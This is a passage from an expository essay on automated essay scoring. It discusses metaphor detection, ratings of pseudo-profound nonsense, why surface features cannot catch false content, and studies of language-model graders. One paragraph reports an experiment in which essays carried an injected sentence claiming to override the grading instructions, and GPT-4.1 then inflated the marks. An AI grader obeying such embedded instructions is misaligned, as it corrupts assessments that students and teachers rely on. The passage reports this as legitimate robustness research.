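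| Does the subject stand for something related to it? If so, there is metonymy. | No. None of the program's rules applies. | No. None of the rules applies. |
| Take the stored fact that connects the preferred subject with the verb. Is there a parallel fact about the actual subject? If so, the sentence is a metaphor. | Yes. Animals drink drinks, and cars use gasoline. | No. Ideas do not use up a liquid. |
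| Result | Metaphor | Anomaly |

For the second test, the program has rules for five kinds of metonymy. One rule replaces a container with its contents, so "Dave drank the glasses" comes to mean that Dave drank the liquid in them.

In the third test, two facts are parallel if their parts are different kinds of the same thing. The program compares the fact about animals drinking with eleven facts about cars, including that they have four wheels and an engine, and only the one about using gasoline matches. In the dictionary, drinking and using are both kinds of "expending", and drinks and gasoline are both kinds of liquid. Animals and cars are also both solid and three-dimensional, but this similarity doesn't count because it has nothing to do with drinking.

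The result therefore depends on one line in the entry for "car". Without it, the program would find no analogy and would classify "The car drank gasoline" as an anomaly. "The idea drank the heart" has the same grammar and violates the same preference, and it would become a metaphor if the program had a line about ideas consuming water. Fass notes that a program reading a poem might search for weaker analogies, and it could then find one that lets it interpret an idea as drinking.

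The method has some trouble even with sentences about cars. In "The car drank coffee", the link between "car" and "drink" is a metaphor and the link between "drink" and "coffee" is literal, so neither link is anomalous on its own, although the sentence is odd. Fass proposes comparing the facts behind the two links, which do not match because one is about cars using gasoline and the other is about people drinking coffee.

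Metaphors that violate no preference are harder to detect, because the program stops at the first test and classifies them as literal. "No man is an island," for example, is literally true. "All men are animals" is a literal statement in a biology lecture but a metaphor when a student says it to her roommate after a date. To tell the two uses apart, the program would need information about the situation as well as the words.

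Fass tested the method on only a small set of sentences, and the metaphors he tried all had the pattern subject, verb, object. Its accuracy has not been measured, and it does not cover "Juliet is the sun". Extending it to that sentence would take more than a new grammar rule. The entry for "sun" could include the fact that planets turn around it, but no ordinary entry for "girl" has a parallel fact. Someone would have to add that Romeo's world turns around Juliet, which comes from the play and is itself a metaphor.

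### Black and Davidson

The philosopher Max Black had already noticed this last problem in his example "Man is a wolf". People and wolves are both predators, but in such different senses that a reader may notice the likeness only after the metaphor suggests it. According to Fass, Black thought that the metaphor evokes a "system of related commonplaces" about wolves, which the reader uses to build a corresponding set of ideas about people. The commonplaces need not be true, only widely accepted.

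On this view, a grader needs to know what people commonly think about the sun as well as the facts about it. An encyclopaedia would give the sun's mass and temperature, which are of little help in interpreting "Juliet is the sun". A fixed list of similarities would not be enough either, because a good new metaphor may create a similarity that nobody has listed.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in his 1978 essay "What Metaphors Mean" that the words of a metaphor have only their literal meaning. On this view, "Juliet is the sun" is false, and its value lies in what it leads a reader to notice. If Davidson is right, no reference answer can state a further meaning for the line, because it has none. He would object to the words "the line means" in passage A. A teacher could still give the student credit for noticing something that is in the play.

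On both views, a grader should not mark "Juliet is the sun" as a factual error. Davidson's view also makes the line between metaphor and nonsense depend heavily on readers, who can find depth in sentences that nobody meant anything by. A generous reader might take even BABEL's question about holidays and gluttony to suggest that people on holiday are noisy and eat too much.

### People who find nonsense profound

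Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, tested how readily people do this. They took sentences from two websites that combine impressive words at random, one of which uses words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a writer on spirituality and health. One of the sentences, "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", is grammatical, so it looks as though somebody was trying to communicate something.

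In the first experiment, 279 Canadian students rated ten of these sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The mean rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. Just over a quarter of the students had an average rating above 3, and only 18% had one below 2.

A later experiment, with 114 people recruited online, added two kinds of meaningful sentence for comparison. The nonsense, which this time included some of Chopra's vaguer real tweets, averaged 2.72. Motivational quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain" averaged 3.05, and mundane statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" averaged 1.44. The nonsense was therefore rated much closer to the quotations than to the mundane statements.

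The experiment gives some reason to distrust a general impression of depth, whether it comes from a person or from a program trained on people's ratings. It does not show that people would give nonsense good marks in an essay. The scale had no option for "meaningless", and the instructions told participants to take a moment to think about what each statement might mean. A teacher marking an answer about metaphor also has a narrower question to answer than how deep a statement seems.

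Pennycook and colleagues also asked the students whether statements such as "A rock lives for a long time" were literally true or true only as metaphors. Those who took more of them literally tended to rate the random sentences as more profound (a correlation of .31, and .45 in a second experiment). People who did better on reasoning puzzles rated the random sentences lower but did not rate the motivational quotations clearly lower, so they seem to have been distinguishing between the two rather than just being harder to impress.

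### Language models given the same sentences

Eight years later, *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and five smaller language models on the same sentences, using the scale from 1 to 5. The paper reports an average rating of 3.70 for the nonsense, compared with 2.56 from people. One model, Tk-Instruct, underrated both the nonsense and the motivational quotations.

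GPT-4 overrated all three kinds of sentence by about the same amount, while most other models overrated the nonsense in particular. Prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step made no difference. But when the prompt included one or three worked examples, its ratings of the nonsense fell to about the human level, and its ratings of the other sentences did not change significantly. This suggests that GPT-4 could already tell the sentences apart to some extent but needed examples of where nonsense belongs on the scale.

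Training on human feedback may partly explain the high ratings. The study compared two versions of Llama-2, and the one further trained on people's judgements of its answers gave consistently higher ratings. This is at most a hint, because it comes from a single pair of models, and all the models in the study are now several generations old.

### Nonsense with a point

A grader that learned to distrust every strange sentence would wrongly reject some meaningful ones. In *Drivel-ology*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,200 examples of what they call "nonsense with depth", in six languages and mostly from social media. In one, the speaker admires Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit so deeply that "I bought all his merchandise". This violates no selectional preference, because people do admire revolutionaries and buy merchandise. A reader who had never heard of Guevara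 would see nothing odd in it, except perhaps the word "anti-capitalist".

The researchers asked seven models to tell such sentences from a mix of ordinary quotations, proverbs and pure nonsense. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.7% correct, and a small Llama model did worst, with 57.8%. Qwen3-8B scored 65.0% with instructions in English and 78.8% with instructions in Mandarin, so the test partly measured how well a model responded to a particular prompt.

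Another test, which is closer to marking an explanation, asked models to choose the correct account of a sentence's hidden point from five options. DeepSeek-V3 chose correctly 86.8% of the time. When the researchers added "none of the above" as a sixth option, its accuracy fell to 15.5%, and both Llama models scored below 2%. Random guessing would give about 17%, so the Llama scores suggest that those models were consistently drawn to the wrong option rather than guessing. Accuracy rose with size among the Qwen3 models, from 6.0% at 4 billion parameters to 45.8% at 14 billion with English instructions.

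Background knowledge affected how the models explained a sentence. One example was "Meng Po: Those who have forgotten their names, please follow me." In Chinese folklore, Meng Po serves the dead a soup that makes them forget. DeepSeek-V3 based its explanation on the myth, while Claude 3.5 Haiku pointed out that people who have forgotten their names could hardly answer the call. Both explanations are reasonable. The human annotators also disagreed about some examples, although all seven had at least a master's degree and a reviewer with training in linguistics and psychology checked their work.

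Wang and colleagues conclude that language models have a deep gap in their understanding of such texts, but their results support this only for the models they tested, which were mostly small. They could not afford to run GPT-5 or other stronger models of the time. Scores on the hardest test improved steeply with model size, which is a reason to expect those stronger models to do better.

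## Why judging content takes knowledge of the subject

Readers get the joke about buying Che Guevara's merchandise only if they know what Guevara stood for, however good their English is. Many mistakes in essays also take knowledge of the subject to spot. A marker can miss a mistake because its record of the essay, such as a list of word counts, leaves out the difference between the right answer and the wrong one. Even with a complete record, it can miss the mistake if it lacks the knowledge to recognise it.

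### Equal features, equal marks

A feature-based scoring program turns a text x into a list of features f(x), and then applies a rule g to that list:

score(x) = g(f(x))

If a rule scores texts only by their features, it gives the same score to any two texts with the same features.

This proof assumes nothing about the rule g, which could be a regression, a random forest or a formula that an expert wrote by hand. Training on more essays changes g but leaves the two lists identical. Adding features helps only if at least one of them differs between the two texts. A program with a random element could give the texts different marks, but each text would be equally likely to get the higher one.

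Passages A and C differ in a few small words as well as in the two nouns. A has "means" where C has "tells us", and C has an extra "and". These small words don't affect the mark, and if A is reworded to match C's, both passages contain the same 33 words, with only "person" and "star" swapped. Their word counts, word lengths, cosines with the question and entity grids are then all the same, so no program that uses only these features can give A a higher mark than C.

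The proof also puts a lower limit on the error. Suppose a teacher would give A a 5 and C a 2. The program gives both the same mark, so its two errors add up to at least 3, and it is wrong by at least 1.5 on one of them.

In practice C gets almost full marks, even though its answer is false. A flexible rule trained to minimise squared error gives each list of features the average human mark for essays with that list. If 99 such essays are like A and one is like C, the program gives them all 4.97, which is the best it can do with the information it has.

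A cleverer marker would do no better with the same record. A Shakespeare scholar given the 33 words in alphabetical order could not tell which of the two passages they came from, although she could quickly mark either passage if she read it.

### What a marker has to know to fault passage C

Now suppose that the marker has the full text but doesn't know the subject. We can imitate this by replacing "person" with the invented word "dorf" and "star" with "blick". One student writes that Juliet is a dorf and not a blick, and another writes that she is a blick and not a dorf. The marker can see that the answers differ, but good grammar gives no reason to prefer either.

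Swapping "person" and "star" turns A into C and vice versa, so a marker with no information that distinguishes the two nouns must give both passages the same mark. Word frequency would distinguish them, since the nouns are not equally common, but it would favour the same noun for Juliet as for Sirius, which really is a star. To get both cases right, a marker needs facts about Juliet and Sirius.

To see everything that is wrong with C, a marker has to know three things:

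- Juliet is a person. This shows that the reason the student gives is false.
- A metaphor describes a thing as something it literally is not, and the sun is a star. This shows that the reason would count against the claim even if it were true.
- "Because" promises a reason that supports the claim. This shows that the student is offering an explanation, and that the explanation fails.

A marker who knew only that Juliet is a person might cross out "star" and think the rest was fine. One who had never heard of Juliet, but knew what a metaphor is, would still notice that describing one star as another is an odd example of a metaphor. A marker who ignored "because" would see a correct statement about the line and a false one about Juliet, and might give half marks. The student roughly defines metaphor in the first sentence, but the marker has to know everything else needed to judge the answer.

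### What readers add to a text

Psychologists have found that ordinary reading also depends on readers adding what they already know. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson distinguish two things a reader constructs. The *textbase* represents the ideas the text expresses and the relations between them. The *situation model* is a mental model of what the text describes, and readers normally have to combine the text with prior knowledge to build it.

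One example is a passage about the heart, which explains that blood flows from the atria to the ventricles through valves that open in one direction, like trapdoors. A reader can form a correct textbase (a mental representation of what the text says) and repeat the passage by rote, or tell you that it is about valves. But to work out what the heart does, they also need to know how the chambers are arranged, which these sentences do not explain. Even "Fred parked the car. He locked the door" requires knowing that cars have doors. We add most such knowledge quickly and automatically, which is probably why we seldom notice how much we contribute.

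The textbase of passage C has no faults. A reader finds the problem only when trying to fit "Juliet is a star" into a model of the play.

Readers who lack the relevant knowledge rely on surface cues, much as a scoring engine does. Kintsch and Rawson describe a 1988 experiment in which Dee-Lucas and Larkin gave physics texts to beginners and to people with graduate training. Some of the content was phrased either as a definition or as a statement of fact. The beginners rated it as more important when it was phrased as a definition, while the advanced readers rated both forms similarly, presumably because they could judge the physics. In another study, readers were more likely to list a concept among a text's main topics if the text kept repeating the same word for it, whether or not the concept was important.

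McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996), in *Are Good Texts Always Better*, tested whether the effect of a text's coherence depends on what the reader already knows. In their first experiment, junior high school students who read one of three versions of a biology text did better with versions that had a clearer overall structure and more explanation. The second experiment used four versions, combining strong or weak links between sentences with strong or weak overall structure. Readers who knew little about the subject benefited from the coherent text, but readers who knew a lot benefited from the least coherent one. The researchers think the gaps made knowledgeable readers work out the missing relations. These readers' advantage with the least coherent text appeared mainly on tasks that need a situation model, such as solving problems, and much less when they recalled the text.

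This result is well known, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition* (Long, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed three papers by McNamara and her collaborators, including this one. It found that on tasks that need a situation model, coherence made no difference in some comparisons. In others, knowledgeable readers did better with the less coherent text, while the other readers either did worse with it or showed no effect.

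Long and colleagues' materials show how knowledge of the subject helps a reader. The researchers wrote two versions of *Star Trek* story summaries. The less coherent version calls one character "Geordi", "LaForge" and "the chief engineer" without explaining that these are the same man. A fan would know this, but anyone else would have to guess, as would a program filling in an entity grid.

A much larger study did not find the interaction. In *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues (2020), including McNamara, gave 511 high-school students a reading test on ecosystems or women's suffrage, with either more or fewer links between sentences. The links had little effect on scores, and that effect didn't depend on how well students knew the subject. Knowledge of the subject strongly predicted scores, and once the researchers accounted for it, basic reading skill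 no longer predicted them. On the ecosystems test, understanding of concepts was a better predictor than knowledge of basic facts or vocabulary. McCarthy and colleagues suspect that some of the links they changed were irrelevant to the questions, so the null result doesn't refute the earlier one.

The broader claim, that knowledge helps people understand what they read, has much better support. *Content knowledge and comprehension* (2025), a review of 108 studies with 68,301 participants, found a correlation of .41 between the two. Teaching people about a subject also improved their reading comprehension, by 0.44 standard deviations on average, though only by 0.21 on standardized tests. Knowledge is therefore one of several influences on reading comprehension in general, and a moderate one. It should matter more for finding a factual mistake, because a reader who doesn't know the fact may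 have no other way to spot the error.

Knowledge can also make an examiner too generous. An examiner who fills in the gaps in an essay, as Crossley and McNamara suggested experts do, may credit the student with a connection the student never made.

### The step that writers leave out

Arguments have gaps between their evidence and their claims. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin points out in *The Uses of Argument* that someone who makes a claim may be asked for evidence ("What have you got to go on?") or asked why that evidence supports the claim ("How do you get there?"). Toulmin calls the answer to the second question a *warrant*, a general statement that permits the step from a given kind of evidence to a given kind of claim.

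| | Claim | Evidence | Warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toulmin's example | Harry is a British subject | Harry was born in Bermuda | A man born in Bermuda will be a British subject |
| Passage A | "Juliet is the sun" is a metaphor | Juliet is a person and not a star | Calling a person the sun is a metaphor |
| Passage C | "Juliet is the sun" is a metaphor | Juliet is a star and not a person | Calling a star the sun is a metaphor |

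People normally state their evidence and leave out the warrant. As Toulmin puts it, "data are appealed to explicitly, warrants implicitly", so the reader has to supply the warrant and decide whether to accept it. That requires some knowledge of nationality law in the Harry example, and in passage C it requires knowing that calling a star the sun is not a metaphor.

Searching the essay for the missing sentence would not help a program. Freeman (2011), in *Toulmin's Problematic Notion of Warrant*, argues that it is a mistake to look for any statement in a text that expresses the warrant. A teacher could not solve the problem by asking students to write down all their warrants either, since somebody would still have to judge whether the warrants were right.

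In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) collected 1,970 arguments from readers' comments on *New York Times* debates. They had people reconstruct each argument's warrant, the unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim, and also collected an alternative warrant that would make the same reason support the opposite claim. One commenter wants to ban the declawing of cats because cats need their claws for defence. This reason supports a ban if most house cats face enemies. If most don't, it does little to support a ban and could even be used against one. The two warrants have almost the same wording, and neither appears in the comment.

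Given a reason and a claim, people picked the right warrant from two options about 80% of the time, or 91% if they had extensive training in reasoning. The best of the researchers' neural networks, which are now long out of date, scored 56%, where guessing gives 50%. Among the people tested, those who were familiar with a topic did no better than those who were not.

This doesn't contradict the claim that judging content takes knowledge of the subject, because the task was to find the warrant that the writer needs, and that warrant may be false. Another commenter argues that marijuana is not a gateway drug, because milk isn't one either, although most people drink it as children. The correct answer is "milk is similar to marijuana", which Habernal and colleagues describe as a false analogy. A reader can see that the argument depends on this comparison using only logic and common sense, but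 needs to know something about drugs to judge whether marijuana is like milk in the relevant way.

Recent work on argument analysis involves the same division. An *enthymeme* is an argument with an unstated part. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) treats an enthymeme as fully reconstructed when its stated and supplied premises together entail the conclusion. Passage C meets that standard if we add the premise that calling a star the sun is a metaphor. The argument would then pass a check of its logic alone, because its only remaining faults are in the premises.

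### Writers in good faith

Defenders of surface checks can reply that hardly any student writes a passage like C to fool a program. Good ideas and good prose usually go together, as the correlation Page found suggests. On this view, look-alike texts are rare, and checks that mark nearly everyone correctly are good enough.

Page's correlation may also have a causal explanation. Perelman discusses Paul Deane's argument that writers who produce text fluently have more attention left for their argument and audience. Perelman objects that the research behind this argument studied schoolchildren who wrote for 12 or 15 minutes, and that computers have since changed how people write. These objections weaken the explanation, but the correlation holds even if the explanation is wrong.

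A more serious problem is that students can be wrong in good faith, for example by writing that whales are fish. Page's proxes correlated .72 with teachers' ratings of ideas, so they account for only about half of the variation in those ratings. Some of the other half is disagreement between teachers, but some must come from students whose ideas are better or worse than their prose. A separate mark for content is useful mainly for those students, and marks based on proxies for style will tend to be wrong for them.

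The proxies can also be unfair to people who write in good faith. E-rater gave African American test-takers lower marks on GRE essays than human markers did. Perelman links this to verb forms that differ from standard English, which e-rater detects well. He also reports that Mark Shermis, a strong advocate of automated scoring, ran the Gettysburg Address through several early engines. The speech, which has only 271 words, got 2s and 3s.

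Students also respond to the way examiners mark. Perelman cites Kenneth Bruffee's 1983 observation that readers of placement essays at Brooklyn College found a whole batch whose paragraphs used the same connectives, "however", "accordingly" and "therefore", in the same order. The students had presumably learned, and may have believed, that connectives make writing coherent. Human readers recognized the trick, but a program that counts connectives would have given the essays higher scores for it.

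So the objection holds for some uses. Proxies can estimate the average standard of a large group, or give practice marks that nobody has a reason to inflate, but they are a poor basis for telling one student that her explanation is right.

### Richer features

The proof applies only to texts with identical features, and a program can record more features. Counting pairs of neighbouring words separates A from C, because A contains "person and" where C contains "star and". If the program keeps the whole text in order, no two different texts have the same features, so the proof no longer applies.

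This is correct, so we can never say that a program is limited in this way without looking at its features. But a program that can tell two texts apart must still determine which is better, and a penalty for "star and" would also penalize the true sentence about Sirius. Longer sequences work better. A penalty for "Juliet is a star" would work, but only because it stores a fact about Juliet as a number.

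A scoring engine could learn few facts this way from marked essays. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ four-word sequences, and a few hundred essays contain a tiny fraction of them. The next student might write that Juliet "belongs to the heavenly bodies", and the penalty would not apply. Either a person has to supply the facts, as in Page's imaginary master essay, or the engine has to learn them from a much larger collection of text.

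### Knowledge learned from text

The best objection to the argument is that programs now learn from such collections. A system that learns to predict words has to learn a good deal about what the words refer to, even though it trains only on text.

Latent semantic analysis was an early method that captured some knowledge of what words mean. Kintsch and Rawson describe a version built from 11 million words of the kind of text an American high-school graduate might have read. They considered it a reasonably good approximation to the way human knowledge is organized. It gave "doctor" and "doctors" a cosine of .79, meaning that they are close in meaning, although the two words seldom occur together. It also put "good" and "bad" (.65) slightly closer together than "doctor" and "physician" (.61). But the method ignores word order, so the equal-features proof still applies, and nothing it has learned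 can be used to distinguish A from C.

A large language model avoids both difficulties. It takes in the words in order, so A and C are different inputs, and it has learned enough about the play to choose between them. The objection is therefore right. The argument is about surface features and does not limit what machines in general can judge.

The surviving claim does more than restate that a surface check, by definition, doesn't judge truth. Its proof lets an outsider test a particular engine without seeing its weights. The outsider needs only to know which features the engine uses and to find two texts that match on them but differ in worth. McGee's altered essay on the Great Depression came close to being such a test. The requirement that a marker know the relevant facts also survives, and it applies to people, language models and anything else that marks essays.

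Having the facts is not the same as using them, as de Langis and colleagues found with a small model that registered contradictions internally but hardly lowered its ratings for them. One remedy is to make the model set out the argument before judging it. *ReviewScore* (2025), a method for detecting misinformed criticisms in reviews of scientific papers, does this in several steps:

1. A language model writes out the premises of a criticism, including the unstated ones.
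2. It translates the premises and the conclusion into formal logic.
3. A solver, a program that checks logical consequence, tests whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the model tries again.
4. A language model judges whether the reconstruction is still faithful to what the reviewer wrote, and sends it back if not.

For passage C, the first step should identify the premise that calling a star the sun is a metaphor. The solver would accept the argument with that premise, so the method could find fault with C only by checking the premises against what the model has learned about metaphors and about Juliet.

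### The "barrier of meaning"

Perelman ends his article on BABEL with the much stronger conclusion that computers should never mark tests that count towards a result, because the technology cannot pass through "the barrier of meaning". He takes the phrase from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

The equal-features proof mostly supports his claim about the version of e-rater he attacked. E-rater's published features do not record whether an argument makes sense, and better training could not change that. But he adds the words "given their current limitations", which limits his claim to the programs of 2020. A permanent barrier would require a difference in meaning that no machine could detect, whatever its input and however much it had learned, and the difference between A and C is not of that kind. One can doubt that a language model understands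 *Romeo and Juliet* and still accept that it can mark C correctly.

Perelman has another objection to machine grading, which would still apply if the models improved. He describes writing as "a mechanism for the transfer of meaning from one mind to another". If that is what a writing test is meant to test, a student whose only reader is a program has not done it, even if the mark is exactly right. This argument is about the purpose of such tests, so people who agree about what machines can judge may still disagree about it. Perelman does see great potential for computers in the writing classroom, as aids to revision and for feedback along the way.

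## What language-model graders get right and what they miss

A large language model can find the fault in passage C, but whether it deducts marks for it depends on how the grader works and what its rubric rewards.

### How a language model marks an essay

The simplest language-model grader is a general-purpose model with a prompt that explains how to mark. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tried this on 1,545 trial exam essays by Estonian students in grades 9 and 12. Each prompt contained:

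- the task, including the question that the student had answered
- one criterion from the official rubric, such as argumentation, with a description of what earns 3, 2, 1 or 0 points
- where relevant, summaries of the source texts that students had to use
- an instruction to explain the reasoning first and then give a score
- the essay

A program sent every essay to the model nine times, once for each criterion, and added the nine scores to get a total out of 27. Asking for all nine scores at once would take fewer calls, but *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that sub-scores from a single call all reflect one general impression of the essay, which testing specialists call a *halo*. Scoring each criterion in a separate call halved the halo.

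The Estonian researchers gave the models no marked essays, so the models had only the rubric's wording as a guide to how strictly to mark. Models interpret such wording very differently. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. In the Estonian study, GPT-4.1 (April 2025) gave the grade 12 essays 4.7 points more on average than people did, while o4-mini (also April 2025) matched the human average for grade 9.

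Other systems use a language model for only part of the grading. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) describes one in which models detect features of an answer, such as signs of collaboration, and a regression fitted to human marks converts these features into a score. The equal-features proof still applies to the second step, so the system cannot penalize a falsehood unless at least one feature reflects it.

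For questions with a right answer, the prompt can also include a reference answer. A language model can recognize a paraphrase of it, while a program that compares the two answers word for word is too strict. In an experiment reported in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching accepted none of 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of 115 correct ones, partly because they used other words.

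*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, uses a fuller version of this set-up. Three models from different developers each receive the case, its reference solution and the essay, and the essay's mark is the median of their scores. The models also mark three control texts for each case: the reference solution, the reference solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The second control is useful because a grader that rewards only legal style would give a high mark to sound legal writing about the wrong case.

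Language-model graders can come close to human graders on ordinary answers. In *QuArch* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether answers about computer architecture were correct and agreed with the experts' consensus 89.4% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other on 90.9% of the answers. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), an open-weight model marked 12,100 TOEFL essays and differed from the official rating by two full bands on only two essays. Both essays break off mid-sentence, so faulty data may explain these differences.

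### Padding, bad spelling and the wrong question

Language-model graders also resist many of the tricks that worked on older engines. The best evidence comes from Walsh and Ivan, whose system uses GPT-5-family models to mark a test of personal and professional skills on a scale from 1 to 5. In one question, two friends leading a group project disagree about how strict the schedule should be, and test-takers must explain how the friends could have worked better with the group.

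The researchers took 545 real answers, altered them in various ways and had the system mark them again. Cohen's *d* is the change in the mark measured in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Change to the answer | Average mark | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Added sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
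| Added summary of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Added stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| 30% of characters changed at random | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 50% of characters changed at random | 1.70 | −1.28 |
| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Summarizing the scenario made the answers 77% longer but did not raise their scores. Simpler language did not lower scores much. In one example, the researchers rewrote an answer from a grade 11.7 reading level to grade 2.5, and the system gave both versions 4.6. The long words that helped BABEL would probably not help much with this system.

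Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, found the opposite for repetition. According to Walsh and Ivan, duplicating an essay in that study raised its mark by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6. Despite the "LLM" in the title, the grader was a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller neural network. It is therefore closer to the older neural scorers, and the result is weak evidence about graders that follow a written prompt. The type of model may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies also used different tests and the answers in the newer one averaged only 54 words.

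The only padding that raised marks was a stock sentence of the sort candidates memorize, a promise to approach the situation in "a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner". The average gain was small, but the marks also became less spread out, so weak answers probably gained more than strong ones.

Answers matched to the wrong question still earned substantial credit when that question tested the same skill. Their average mark fell to 2.38 on a scale that starts at 1, compared with 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill. Counting from that minimum, the same-skill answers kept about two thirds of the points they had earned on their own question. The system checks for the same features in answers to every question on a given skill, so an answer that shows collaboration gets credit for it even if it discusses the wrong group of people. A student who memorized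 one good answer for each skill would not get top marks, but would score well above someone who wrote nothing useful.

None of these experiments tested writing that is fluent but false, which is the problem with passage C. Such writing is unlikely in this kind of test, because a proposal for running a group project can be unwise but is rarely false. Walsh and Ivan studied only one system, and both work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test.

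Language models have also made grading vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which text in an essay gives the grader instructions. Karjus and colleagues added a sentence to 100 of the grade 9 essays that claimed to override the grading instructions and demanded the maximum score. GPT-4.1 raised its marks by an average of 6.4 points out of 27, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points. The grading prompt had no protection against injection, and the researchers did not test other models. Still, a regression on word counts could not have made this mistake, because it does not follow instructions in an essay.

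### Questions the grader cannot answer

A grader without a reference answer has to recognize a correct answer on its own. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how well graders do this on questions that they get wrong themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, for example on how a two-year lease of telephones affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked each of the 1,200 answers wrong if any part of it was wrong. Five of the six models then marked the same answers.

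GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly, more than any other model tested. In one grading task, it had to pick the correct answer from a pair, using its own answer to the question as the reference. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on the questions it had answered incorrectly.

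The difficulty of marking those questions may contribute to the lost agreement but cannot fully explain it, because the models recovered much of that agreement on the same questions when given a reference answer written by an expert. With an expert's reference, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could mark better than GPT-4o could without one.

The reference has to be right. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.69 when the grader had an expert's reference, 0.46 when it had none and 0.21 when it had one the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Real references are sometimes wrong too. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 answers GPT-4 had written for the older benchmark and found a wrong result or bad reasoning in 15 of them.

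*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a more recent experiment that separates the effect of knowledge from that of the reference answer. It measures *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of good answers a judge accepts and the share of bad answers it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5. The same judge marked the same 500 pairs under different conditions.

| What the judge received | Balanced accuracy |
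|---|---|
| Neither the knowledge needed nor a reference answer | 0.645 |
| The knowledge needed | 0.852 |
| The reference answer | 0.919 |

This is fairly direct evidence that a grader's knowledge of the subject limits how well it can grade, since the judge stayed the same and only its information changed. According to the study, part of the reference's advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference and the judge only has to notice the match.

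That advantage disappears for tasks with many good answers. When the judge had one good summary as a reference for checking others, it flagged more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was small enough that it might be chance. Essay questions also have many good answers, so a student who explains metaphor using the London Underground map could deserve full marks despite matching passage A badly.

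### When the model and the answer key disagree

A judge may also ignore the reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones. In one case, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. They then asked thirteen models to grade two answers against the wrong reference, one that matched it and one that gave the original answer. The table shows how often some of the models graded correctly on SciQ, a set of science questions.

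| Model | Original reference | Randomly swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o scored close to 50%, which is what a judge would score by marking every answer wrong. Most of the errors came from rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference. When the swapped reference was an answer the judge itself had given to the question, the drop in accuracy almost vanished. So these models could follow a reference as long as it agreed with what they had learned.

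Lee and colleagues go too far in calling this a fundamental limitation of language-model judges. In their own results, GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points on any of the four sets of questions. The reasoning version of Qwen also did much better than the ordinary one, but prompting the weaker models to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

Ignoring a wrong answer key counted as a mistake in this experiment because the instructions told the models to follow the key. A teacher whose key accidentally called Juliet a star would still be glad if the grader ignored it. But ignoring the key does harm when the key is right and the model's information is out of date, or when a course teaches a definition that differs from the usual one. A model like GPT-4o would then mark students down for learning what the teacher taught them.

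### Legal judgments that looked convincing

Reference answers are easiest to use when a question has one short answer. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested a harder case, the written exam for members of the Polish body that hears appeals about public contracts. Candidates read about a dispute and write a reasoned judgment. Three language models took the 2025 exam, and the official examining committee marked their judgments. GPT-4o was then given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and marked the same judgments.

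| Writer of the judgment | Legal provisions, out of 30 (examiners / GPT-4o) | Analysis of facts, out of 30 | Language, out of 10 | Total, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 5 / 27 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 8 / 27 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 0 / 28 | 4 / 25 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

The examiners gave the three judgments no marks for their use of legal provisions. The judgments cited articles that do not exist, applied real ones to the wrong points, or just repeated those in the exam paper. GPT-4o gave each judgment 28 out of 30. Its language scores were within a point of the examiners' for the two better-written judgments, but far too high for Bielik's, which the examiners found too terse to understand.

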